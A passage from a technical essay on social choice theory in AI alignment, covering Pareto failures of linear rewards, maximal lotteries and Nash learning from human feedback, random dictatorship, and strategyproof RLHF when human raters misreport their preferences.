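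It also relies on every rater's ranking fitting the features. If that is true, any one rater's weights satisfy all the unanimous preferences, so a solution must exist. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop this assumption in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They adjust each response's reward individually and look for the smallest adjustments that satisfy the conditions. New responses have no adjustments, so only the weights are useful after training. They therefore also penalize comparisons that the weights get wrong on their own. On a dataset called Machine Deliberation, the resulting weights violated majority and unanimous preferences 16 percent less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit did, which is a useful gain, though many violations remained.

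A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee Pareto either. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto can fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width. These are worst cases, and the counterexamples get larger as the model becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the counterexample uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a weighted sum (d = 1) and 112 for degree 10.

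These failures can matter even though large groups of raters are rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a use where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each giving a ranking of the responses. A Pareto failure then means that a response can be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher reward.

Their remedy is to restrict the comparisons, not the preferences. In the table, the loss depends mostly on pairs that are far apart, and only one pair differs in the direction that separates C from D. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards satisfy Pareto if the compared pairs all differ by the same amount and their differences are spread evenly across all directions. Pairwise majority consistency can still fail. Developers can try to meet this condition because they choose which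 responses to compare, whereas an economist can only hope that voters' preferences are single-peaked. Exact uniformity is an idealization, though, because the pairs have to come from text that a model can write.

### Changing the features

Developers can also choose the features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how this choice affects the disagreement that a reward model has to deal with. They measure its excess loss, which is the gap between its loss and that of an ideal predictor that knows what share of raters prefers each response in every pair. For a given pair, let p be the true share, and let q be the average share over all the pairs that the features cannot distinguish from it. Let s be the share that the rewards predict. Then

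excess loss = average of KL(p, q) + average of KL(q, s)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two shares are equal and positive otherwise. The first term is the representation loss, the information that the features discard. The second is the aggregation loss, which remains because one set of rewards may be unable to match all the shares at once.

Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses in a cycle, where two-thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If the features do not distinguish the first response from the third, the two must have equal rewards, so the model predicts an even split between them instead of a two-thirds preference. Even if the features distinguish all three responses, no rewards can match all three preferences. Each would require a reward gap of log 2, for a total of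 3 log 2 around the cycle, but reward gaps around a cycle always add up to zero.

Richer features reduce the representation loss. Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the aggregation loss, which tends to rise as the features reveal more cycles. They tested this on synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. As they added dimensions to the representation, the representation term fell and the aggregation term rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size, which suggests that a reward model's representation can be too rich.

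The decomposition itself doesn't support that conclusion. In the cycle example, the lowest total loss is the same whether the features distinguish all three responses, two of them or none. Only the split between the two terms changes. More generally, if a richer representation keeps everything in the poorer one, a reward model can still give the same rewards as before, so the lowest achievable total loss never rises. With representations nested in this way, a minimum at an intermediate size has to come from how the experimenters fitted or limited the rewards. Coarse features, like single labels, conceal disagreement without resolving it.

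The aggregation loss also does not measure how often majorities cycle. Suppose 90 percent of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 10 percent rank them C, B, A. The majorities do not cycle, because A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each by 90 to 10. But rewards that match the 90 percent for A over B and for B over C would predict about 99 percent for A over C instead of the actual 90, so the loss cannot be zero. The MT-Bench result is evidence that a single set of rewards does not exactly fit people's judgments of chatbot answers, but the majorities could still be perfectly consistent.

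### A separate model for each user

If the aim is to serve each user well, there may be no need to combine their preferences. In the table above, the first two raters could each have a model that favours A, and the third could have one that favours D. Arrow's theorem is then harmless, because each user is a dictator only over their own model. Mishra's proposal of models for particular groups would still require combining preferences within each group.

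The drawback is that each model has to learn from one person's data. Sorting nine responses to a single prompt can take at least 19 comparisons, and few users would do that for many prompts. Linear social choice reduces this problem somewhat, because a user's weights on a modest number of features determine a ranking of every response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalization among the alternatives to a single reward model and cautions that some of this work is "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

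Separate models also don't help when people care about what other people's models do. Mishra applied Amartya Sen's theorem about individual rights to RLHF, and Sen's 1970 example shows the problem. Two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, but would rather read it than have nobody read it.

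Suppose people may decide for themselves what they read. Prude would rather nobody read the book than read it, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. These three rankings form a cycle, so every outcome violates either somebody's right to choose or a unanimous preference.

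Now suppose that Lewd and Prude each have a personal chatbot with a setting that lets it write erotic fiction. Given a free choice, Lewd turns the setting on and Prude leaves it off. If their preferences match those about the book, both would rather have it on for Prude and off for Lewd. They could agree to swap settings, but each would then give up control of their own chatbot, which was the point of having separate ones.

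Sen's theorem, like Arrow's, assumes a universal domain. Personalization avoids the theorem by restricting the domain to users who care only about their own models. This restriction is plausible for tone, length and level of detail, but much less plausible when a chatbot helps its user harass a neighbour, break into a computer or write political propaganda, because those responses affect people who did not ask for them. For such cases, someone has to set limits that apply to every personal model, which means combining the preferences of people who disagree.

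## Choosing by lottery

When one model has to serve people who disagree, its developers can use a rule that assigns a probability to each option and then draw the outcome by lottery. Gibbard's 1973 theorem about manipulation does not cover such rules, and in 1977 he worked out how much they add to what is possible.

### Drawing a dictator

When a voting rule uses chance, voters have to compare lotteries. Such a rule is strategyproof if no voter can raise their expected utility by submitting a false ranking, whatever utilities lie behind their true ranking. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that are each either unilateral or duple. A unilateral rule depends on only one person's ranking, and a duple rule allows only two alternatives, fixed in advance, to win.

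A further condition, unanimity, requires that an alternative win for certain if everyone ranks it first. With three or more alternatives, this excludes duple rules from the mix, because everyone might favour an alternative outside the fixed pair. Any unilateral rule in the mix must also choose an alternative that everyone ranks first. Since such a rule depends on only one person's ranking, it must choose that person's favourite however the others vote, so it is a dictatorship. This leaves only random dictatorship, which picks a person with fixed probabilities and chooses their favourite.

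Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, credit this consequence to Hugo Sonnenschein and consider it much more positive than the 1973 theorem, because the rule can give everyone the same chance of being picked. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) explains that the result assumes strict rankings. You gain nothing by lying under random dictatorship, because a truthful ballot gets you your favourite if you are picked, and your ballot has no effect if you aren't. Each response's chance of winning equals the share of raters who rank it first, so with the eleven raters, A wins with probability 5/11, B with 4/11 and C with 2/11.

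The weakness is that the rule ignores everything below first place. Suppose three housemates are choosing a film:

| Housemate | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | W | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | W | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | W | X | Y |

W beats every other film by two votes to one, but random dictatorship never chooses it. Suppose each housemate values their favourite film at 1, their second choice at 0.9 and the others at 0. The lottery then gives each of them 1/3 on average, while W would give them 0.9, so all three would be better off with W. If they value their second choice at only 0.1, all three are better off with the lottery, even though their rankings are the same.

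### Maximal lotteries

A different kind of lottery uses the majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn arrived at it independently in 1984. It starts from a table of majority margins, which for the eleven raters looks like this:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| B | −3 | 0 | +7 |
| C | +1 | −7 | 0 |

The entry +3 means three more raters prefer A to B than prefer B to A. If a lottery chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c, its expected margin against B is 3a − 7c. A lottery is maximal if its expected margin against every alternative is zero or more.

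Such a lottery always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each name a response, and the second player pays the first the margin in the table. The game is like rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that each player can guarantee at least the value of the game by randomizing, and that value is zero because both players are in the same position.

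For the eleven raters, the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 7/11, 1/11 and 3/11. The expected margin against B is then 3 × 7/11 − 7 × 3/11 = 0, and it is also zero against A and C. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B, the Borda winner, has the smallest chance because C beats A by only one vote.

If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it, so it would choose film W. The lottery chooses at random only when there is no Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues derive the same condition for the equivalent AI method described below. Brandl and colleagues report simulations with up to 30 alternatives in which the lottery gave fewer than four of them, on average, any chance of being chosen, whereas random dictatorship nearly always gives every alternative some chance.

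Under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are also provably the only rule with two kinds of consistency. If two groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Adding near-copies of one alternative does not change the chances of the others. No rule without chance has both properties. The second property matters for language models because they can phrase almost any answer in thousands of ways.

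Maximal lotteries are not strategyproof. Suppose one of the five raters who rank A, B, C reports B, A, C instead. The margin for A over B falls from 3 to 1, and the probabilities of A, B and C become 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9. By ranking A lower, the rater raises A's chance from 64 to 78 percent and cuts the chance of C, their last choice, from 27 to 11 percent.

That gain depends on the cycle. A voter who prefers another alternative to the Condorcet winner already ranks it higher, so no lie can make it the new Condorcet winner. Brandt (2023), in *Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes on Super Condorcet Domains*, studies profiles with an odd number of voters and a Condorcet winner. On this domain, the strategyproof rules under which every alternative can win with certainty are mixtures of dictatorships and the rule that picks the Condorcet winner. On any larger domain that is sufficiently connected,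 the only such rules are random dictatorships. With an odd number of voters, no one can therefore gain by misreporting under a maximal lottery when there is a Condorcet winner and no single voter can create a cycle.

### What Arrow's theorem becomes

Lotteries also change Arrow's problem if preferences no longer have to be transitive. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) drop that requirement and let people and the group compare lotteries as well as single alternatives. They keep Pareto and independence, allow any ranking of the alternatives themselves, and strengthen the no-dictator condition so that the rule must treat everyone alike. Without transitivity, the group may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as long as there is some lottery to which it prefers no other.

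Their first theorem shows that, with at least four alternatives and a varied enough domain, a rule can meet these conditions only if each person prefers whichever of two lotteries is more likely to produce the better result. If people compare lotteries this way and there are at least five alternatives, exactly one rule meets the conditions. It ranks one lottery above another when the first has a positive expected majority margin over the second, so its top-ranked lotteries are the maximal lotteries.

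The escape therefore includes a demanding domain restriction. Suppose a user ranks three responses to a medical question: A is excellent, B is nearly as good, and C is dangerous. The restriction implies that the user prefers a lottery with a 51 percent chance of A and a 49 percent chance of C to getting B for certain, because the lottery is more likely to beat B than to lose to it. Most people would choose B, though Brandl and Brandt cite experiments in which people did compare gambles this way, which makes the assumption more plausible for small stakes. But they also show that the impossibility returns if people maximize expected utility and may have any utilities, even when the group is allowed to have cyclic preferences. An exception is when everyone only sorts the alternatives into good and bad, in which case the rule is approval voting and needs no lottery.

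### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, devised a training method that aims at such a lottery. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cycles. They then look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

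maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

where P is the chance that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. The solution wins at least half the time against any opponent, counting ties as half a win. Hollender and Kraiczy note that it coincides with a maximal lottery because the two games have the same payoffs up to a change of scale and a constant. With the eleven raters, for example, P(A preferred to B) is 7/11, which is 1/2 plus the margin of 3 divided by 22.

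Training works by self-play. The model writes one response, an opponent based on the same model writes another, and training makes the model's response more likely if the preference model rates it above the opponent's. Plain self-play can cycle. If C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, a model that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again. The average of all its past versions converges, but storing many large models takes a lot of memory. Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, instead uses a blend of the current model and the starting model as the opponent. They prove that the latest version then approaches an equilibrium, at least when training can adjust each response's probability separately.

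That equilibrium belongs to a slightly different game because the method, as is usual in RLHF, penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, but it also changes the lottery. If the starting model gives A, B and C equal chances and the penalty has weight 0.1, the eleven raters' preferences produce a lottery of about 52, 31 and 17 percent instead of 64, 9 and 27. The penalty moves B ahead of C even though the raters' preferences are unchanged.

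Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing text, with a large language model as the judge. The best version of Nash-MD beat the RLHF baseline 60 percent of the time, while plain self-play won 49 percent. They caution that these results do not show that one approach is better, since the two use different learned models of preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces several later methods to the same self-play template and bounds the welfare that a maximal lottery can lose.

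Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, extend the link to raters who are indifferent between some responses. The method still finds a maximal lottery if indifferent raters choose at random. They also ran three experiments with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which had to name a favourite colour. Each used 2,048 comparisons sampled from an invented population, and compared standard RLHF with a self-play method:

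- Two-fifths of the population ranked red, green, blue, and three-fifths ranked blue, red, green. RLHF almost always answered red, the Borda winner. Self-play almost always answered blue, the Condorcet winner.
- With green removed, both methods answered blue. Only RLHF had changed its answer, even though nobody had changed their mind about red and blue.
- With a perfectly balanced cycle, self-play gave each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green.

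In the experiments, the algorithms behave as the theory predicts when there are three one-word answers and the true preferences are known. The experiments don't show how close self-play comes to a maximal lottery over long answers, where the preference model has to predict most comparisons. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic voting system that gets around Arrow's theorem, but this is true only under Brandl and Brandt's restriction on how people compare lotteries.

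Munos and colleagues argue that their solution can reflect the diversity of human preferences better than RLHF. In their example with three nearly equal groups, the highest-reward policy gives only one answer, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes switches it to another. The equilibrium mixes all three answers and shifts only slightly. But this advantage comes from the cycle in the groups' preferences. In the first colour experiment, the two-fifths who like red best never get it, whereas random dictatorship would give it to them two-fifths of the time. Letting users choose among several samples doesn't help, because every sample is blue. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) similarly proves that sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy does not meet its standard for satisfying diverse users, though other policies do.

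### One model in place of many dictators

Carrying out a random dictatorship seems to require a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, show that under certain assumptions a single model will do. Their setting is linear social choice, with every query a choice between two options. They summarize a model by its impact vector:

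impact = average over queries of (chance of choosing the first option − 1/2) × (first option's features − second option's features)

Suppose every query offers two answers, which differ by one unit of detail in half of the queries and by one unit of politeness in the other half. A model that picks the more detailed answer 80 percent of the time, and tosses a coin when the answers differ in politeness, has an impact of 0.15 on detail and 0 on politeness. A person's gain over a model that always tosses a coin is the sum of each impact multiplied by the weight that person gives it. Someone who gives detail a weight of 2 gains 0.3, and someone who gives it a weight of −1 loses 0.15.

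This makes it easy to find strategyproof rules. A rule is strategyproof if each person's reported weights determine their vote on each query, and the chance of choosing an option never falls as its votes increase. Nobody can gain by lying, because a false vote on a query never makes the voter's preferred answer more likely, and a person's total gain is the sum of their gains on separate queries. Majority voting on each query qualifies, so there are more strategyproof rules here than Gibbard's theorem allows. The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences over the outcomes. Here an outcome is a whole pattern of answers, and people's preferences over patterns have to follow from their weights.

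Random dictatorship is a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Drawing one person to decide every query gives everybody the same expected welfare as drawing a new person for each query. A single model can replace all these people, with its own randomness taking the place of the draw. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the achievable impacts form a convex set, so the average of everyone's ideal impacts is also in it. If the average lies inside the set, exactly one choice of weights on the relevant features produces it. If it lies on the edge, a model can approximate it as closely as desired.

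The equivalence holds for average welfare over all queries, but not necessarily for individual answers. When the average lies inside the set, the single model gives both options some chance on every query where their features differ. It will therefore sometimes choose an option that everyone rejects, which a random dictatorship never does, and offset the loss on other queries. The result also assumes that the developers know which queries the model will receive. If the mix of queries changes, the model and the random dictatorship can produce different average welfare.

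Wojtowicz and colleagues derive a similar result for RLHF. If the training queries match those in use, a fitted model has the same impact as picking a random labeler for each query and following their choice. This result applies to a model that answers with the fitted probabilities. The finding that RLHF favours the Borda winner applies when a developer then trains the policy to seek the highest reward.

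In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all the achievable welfare. The risk is greatest when a few people care a great deal and many care slightly. If nine people each gain 1 from an option and a tenth loses 10, the option lowers total welfare, but the lottery still chooses it nine times in ten. To measure the loss in practice, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's weights from records of real choices. People had chosen which patient should receive a kidney, where a charity should send donated food, whom to save in trolley problems from the Moral Machine survey, and which chatbot response was better in the Community Alignment dataset.

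| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost by random dictatorship | Held-out choices that the weights predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Food donations | 0.52 | 31.0% | 79.5% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 60.1% |

A margin of 1 means that everyone agrees, and 0 means an even split. The loss is a share of the largest gain in total welfare that a model could achieve over a coin toss. The loss is larger where people are more divided, but there are only four datasets, and the food data came from only 19 people. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable, because the estimated weights predict only 60 percent of choices there, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The totals also assume that the weights measure strength of preference on a common scale. Random dictatorship left some of the 2,387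 people in Community Alignment worse off than a coin toss would, but so did RLHF and the model that maximized total welfare.

### Which decisions to leave to chance

A language model usually samples its answers anyway, so a lottery over low-stakes replies does little harm. If users disagree about whether an explanation should open with an example, each group can get the version it prefers some of the time. Similarly, in voting, Brandl and colleagues expect people to object to a lottery for the US presidency, but suggest one for coworkers who choose a lunch place every day, since the luck evens out over many draws.

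When a lottery settles a single irreversible decision, there are no later draws to compensate the losers. Suppose an AI agent has to decide whether to delete an archive that eleven people share, and seven of them want to keep it. Random dictatorship deletes it with probability 4/11, and if that happens, the seven gain nothing from the lottery except the knowledge that the odds were fair. Fair odds are worth more when two patients have an equal claim to one kidney, because one of them has to lose and a draw favours neither. In the archive case, the group can keep the archive now and delete it later, but can't undo a deletion, and a rule that considers only first choices ignores this difference.

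If one rater in a thousand wants the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, random dictatorship allows the explanation once in a thousand requests on average, and someone who asks a thousand times has a 63 percent chance of getting it. A maximal lottery never gives the explanation if refusing is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. Under random dictatorship, developers could instead remove certain responses before the draw. The rule stays strategyproof as long as the list of removed responses does not depend on the ballots, but it no longer respects unanimity when everyone wants something on the list. Someone also has to decide what goes on the list by a method other than the lottery.

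Developers must also decide how often to draw. If they draw one person for the whole model, everyone else lives with that person's views until the next version, and having had an equal chance is little comfort. A draw for each query spreads the luck more evenly. But the two methods give the same expected welfare only if total welfare is the sum of the welfare from each query, and it often isn't. With a new draw at each step, an agent that moves a company's records might follow one person's plan and then another's, and produce a result that neither wanted. For work like this, one draw should cover all the decisions that depend on each other, which could mean one draw per conversation or per task.

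## Tolerating small incentives to misreport

Random dictatorship removes every reason to lie, but it uses only each person's first choice. A rule can use more of each person's ranking if it only has to keep the gain from lying small. Lying takes some effort, and many people dislike it, so nobody may lie if the gain is small enough.

Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, turn this idea into a definition. Each voter has a utility between 0 and 1 for every possible winner. A rule is ε-strategyproof, or approximately strategyproof, if for every voter, every profile and every false ranking,

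expected utility from the honest ballot + ε ≥ expected utility from the false ballot

ε is an amount of utility, so if it is 0.01, lying can raise a voter's expected utility by at most 1 percent of the scale. The expectation is only over the rule's own randomness, so the limit applies even to a voter who has seen every other ballot.

Tolerating small incentives to misreport doesn't help when a rule doesn't use chance. When one of the eleven raters lied under the Borda count, the winner changed from B to A. A rater who values A at 1 and B at almost 0 would gain almost the whole scale from that lie. Birrell and Pass note that when three or more alternatives can win, dictatorships are still the only rules without chance that meet the relaxed requirement.

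### Making each ballot matter less

Their solution is to add noise to an ordinary voting rule. For each alternative, count how many ballots would have to change for the ordinary rule to choose it. The actual winner needs no changes. Then draw the result by lottery, with each alternative's chance proportional to

max(1 − ξ × number of ballots, 0), where ξ = ε / (m(m + 1 + ε))

and m is the number of alternatives. One false ballot changes each count by at most 1, so it barely affects the odds. An alternative that needs more than 1/ξ changed ballots has no chance of winning.

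This works well in a large election. With 100 million voters, three candidates and ε = 0.001, Birrell and Pass calculate that the lottery always picks a candidate within 12,500 ballots of victory. With 1,000 raters, three responses and ε = 0.05, the limit is 243 ballots, so a response can win the lottery even if almost a quarter of the raters would have to change their ballots for it to win the ordinary vote. With eleven raters and the same ε, all three responses have nearly equal chances regardless of how the raters vote.

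Birrell and Pass also prove that these difficulties are unavoidable. If ε shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of voters n grows, the only possible rules are Gibbard's lotteries over unilateral and duple rules. An approximately strategyproof rule also cannot choose an ordinary rule's winner with high probability on every profile, unless the ordinary rule is a dictatorship. In a close election, one ballot decides the ordinary rule's winner, so a lottery that nearly always agreed with that rule would give the ballot nearly as much power.

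Procaccia (2010), in *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, keeps strategyproofness exact and relaxes the choice of winner instead. Many voting rules give each alternative a score, so a strategyproof lottery can be measured by the fraction of the top score it achieves on average. Under plurality, the score is the number of first-place votes. In the eleven-rater example, random dictatorship picks a response with 4.1 first-place votes on average, which is 82 percent of A's 5. With four alternatives, the fraction is lowest, at two-thirds, when the leader has half the votes and the other three have a sixth each. With m alternatives, the worst-case fraction is 2/(√m + 1), which is only 18 percent for a hundred alternatives, and no strategyproof rule avoids this kind of decline. For the Copeland rule, picking two alternatives at random and holding a majority vote between them achieves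 at least half the top score on average.

### Large groups

In *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (2019), Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish propose a weaker requirement than Birrell and Pass's. It limits the average gain from misreporting over other people's possible reports, rather than the gain at every profile. Suppose everyone else's reports are independent draws from a probability distribution in which every report is possible. A mechanism is strategyproof in the large if, for any such distribution and any ε above zero, the expected payoff from reporting honestly is within ε of the best achievable by any report once the group is large enough.

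For example, suppose a government auctions many identical bonds, and a bidder values one at 100 when the market price is about 95. In a uniform-price auction, all the winners pay the same market-clearing price. Bidding low helps a bidder only if it lowers that price, and one bidder's effect on the price vanishes as the market grows, so the auction passes. In a pay-as-bid auction, an honest bidder pays 100 and gains nothing, while one who bids 96 gains 4. This auction fails because the incentive to bid low remains even with a million bidders.

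For voting rules, the test is too easy to pass. Even if a large electorate is evenly split between two options, the chance that one ballot decides the result is about 0.8/√n, or 0.8 percent with 10,000 other voters. The expected gain from a lie therefore shrinks toward zero as the electorate grows under the Borda count, plurality and most other familiar rules. But an honest ballot loses its influence for the same reason, so the test does little to distinguish good voting rules from bad ones. A rule that passes with a large electorate may also fail with a panel of eleven, or with raters who coordinate their reports.

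### How often lying pays

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only that some profile gives somebody a reason to lie. If such profiles were rare enough, nobody would need to worry about them. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai, Nathan Keller and Noam Nisan ruled out extreme rarity for three alternatives, and Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel did so for four or more. Both results concern rules that treat the alternatives alike, and voters who are equally likely to have any ranking. If such a rule differs from every dictatorship on at least a share D of profiles, Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel prove that the share on which someone can gain by lying is at least

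D² / (10⁴ × n³ × m³⁰)

With 100 voters, four alternatives and D = 0.1, the bound is about one in 10³⁰. It is useless as an estimate, but it matters because it falls only as a power of n, which rules out an exponential decline. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) summarizes this line of research as showing that opportunities to manipulate are relatively common, which is more than this bound establishes.

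For familiar rules, the share is much larger. With 100 random voters, the Borda scores of two given alternatives typically differ by about 14 points. With three alternatives, one false ballot can close a gap of at most one point. Gaps this small are uncommon but far from negligible, and their frequency falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of voters n grows.

In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested another defence, making profitable lies too hard to compute. They found a voting rule for which finding such a lie is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. But they showed that voters can manipulate many standard rules with a simple procedure. Under the Borda count, for example, a voter who wants A to win ranks A first, then fills each lower place with any alternative that won't overtake A there.

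NP-hardness is a worst-case property, so a voting rule can be NP-hard to manipulate even if most cases are easy. Conitzer and Sandholm argue in *Nonexistence of Voting Rules That Are Usually Hard to Manipulate* that most cases are easy. Often a manipulator can affect only which of two front-runners wins, and ranking one of them first and the other last is enough. If there are few alternatives, a computer can also try every ballot. Three responses allow 6 strict rankings, and nine allow 362,880. Both methods assume that the voter knows everyone else's ballot. Raters of chatbot responses don't usually see each other's labels, so lack of information is a better barrier to manipulation than NP-hardness.

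### How one rater can steer RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies approximate strategyproofness to reward learning. In its model, k raters each compare n pairs of responses. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and each rater wants the trained policy to earn a high average reward under their own weights. A rater lies by labelling pairs according to different weights, and ε is now measured in units of reward.

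Some methods fit a separate reward model to each rater and then combine the models. Suppose response X has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of politeness, while response Y has 0.75 of detail and no politeness. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about politeness, each with a weight of 1. If both are honest, X has a total reward of 1 and Y has 0.75, so a method that maximizes the total picks X, and rater 1 gets 0.5. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike politeness, reporting a weight of −1 for it, X's total falls to 0.5, so the method picks Y and rater 1 gets 0.75. A similar lie works against a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater.

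The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten raters each give detail a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about rhyme, with a weight of 1. One response has 0.99 units of detail. Another has no detail, 0.01 units of rhyme and one unit of bullet points, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh rater pretends to care only about bullet points, also with a weight of 1, the second response appears to be worth 1 and beats the first, which is worth 0.99, although the second response's true total is 0.01.

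Raters only choose between pairs, so they can't state a weight directly. But they can exaggerate one by choosing more consistently, because the Bradley–Terry formula treats consistency as strength of preference. A reward gap of 0.1, for example, implies that a rater picks the better response only about 52 percent of the time. The bullet-point attack also works only if the honest raters care much less than the method allows. If the ten had given detail a weight of 1, the first response would have totaled 9.9, and one rater could not have overturned it.

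### The price of exact honesty

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that rules out all such lies will, on some problems, achieve at most about 1/k of the best possible welfare. The proof gives every response its own feature, so raters can rank the responses in any order and RLHF becomes an election. A strategyproof training method is then a strategyproof voting rule, which by Gibbard's theorem on lotteries is essentially a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two fixed alternatives.

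Suppose each of the k raters has a different favourite, worth 1, and they all share a second choice worth almost 1. Everything else is worth almost nothing. The shared second choice has a total value of almost k, but a dictator picks their own favourite, for a total of about 1. A rule limited to two alternatives can pick the second choice only if it is one of the two. The proof includes many possible second choices, so at least one of them must have a very small chance of being picked under these rules. The three housemates' choice of film has the same structure.

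With a hundred raters, then, the guarantee can be no better than 1 percent, but this is the worst case. Random dictatorship came much closer to the best possible welfare in the four datasets from the previous section. Developers may also have other strategyproof rules available. For example, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that developers can use majority voting on each query if each query offers only two options.

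### A median of reward models

To avoid this cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues use the median, which stopped the housemates from gaining by exaggerating their preferred temperature. Their algorithm is called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights under which a rater's labels would have been most probable. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each rater's labels.
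2. Around each fit, mark out the region of weights that are still plausible given the labels. More labels make this region smaller.
3. Take one set of weights from each rater's region and find the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for every possible selection gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under whichever of those medians is worst for it.
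5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

The analysis assumes that developers can raise or lower the policy's average level of each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then pushes each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive, and to its minimum if it is negative, so the raters are effectively voting on whether they want more or less of each feature. Your vote matters only if the other raters' votes don't already decide the outcome, and in that case you do best by reporting the true direction of your preference. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that every strategyproof method in their own setting similarly offers each person a menu that depends only on other people's reports, and then gives them their favourite item on it.

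If the algorithm had every rater's exact weights, it would be exactly strategyproof. Removing a single rater's incentive to lie requires only that rater's exact weights. The remaining incentive comes from errors in estimating them. A rater who slightly prefers polite responses may, by chance, appear to dislike them, and exaggerating the preference makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that exaggeration in the true direction does not weaken their welfare guarantee.

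They bound a rater's gain from lying by

C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Apart from the logarithm and the constant, the bound is of order κ√(d/n). The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of comparisons that this rater makes.
- d is the number of features.
- κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the features that a policy might change. If there is one feature, which policies can set anywhere from −1 to 1, and the paired responses differ by x, then κ is 1/x. With d such features, and pairs that differ by one unit on each of them independently, κ is √d.
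- k is the number of raters, which matters only through the logarithm.
- C does not depend on n, but it grows quickly with the size of the rewards. It includes a factor of about 5 if rewards can be as large as 1, and about 150 if they can be as large as 5, because labels reveal little about the size of a preference that is always strong.

With 100 features and κ = 10, the bound on the possible gain is about C for 10,000 comparisons and C/10 for a million, ignoring the logarithm. But the comparisons all have to come from the same rater, so recruiting more raters doesn't reduce the bound. At one comparison a minute, 10,000 take 167 hours, and a million take about eight years of full-time work.

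More data also can't replace the assumption that features vary independently. Suppose the only options are X and Y from the earlier example, or a mixture of the two, and that three raters have these weights:

| | Weight on detail | Weight on politeness | Value of X | Value of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Rater 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
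| Median weights | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.525 |

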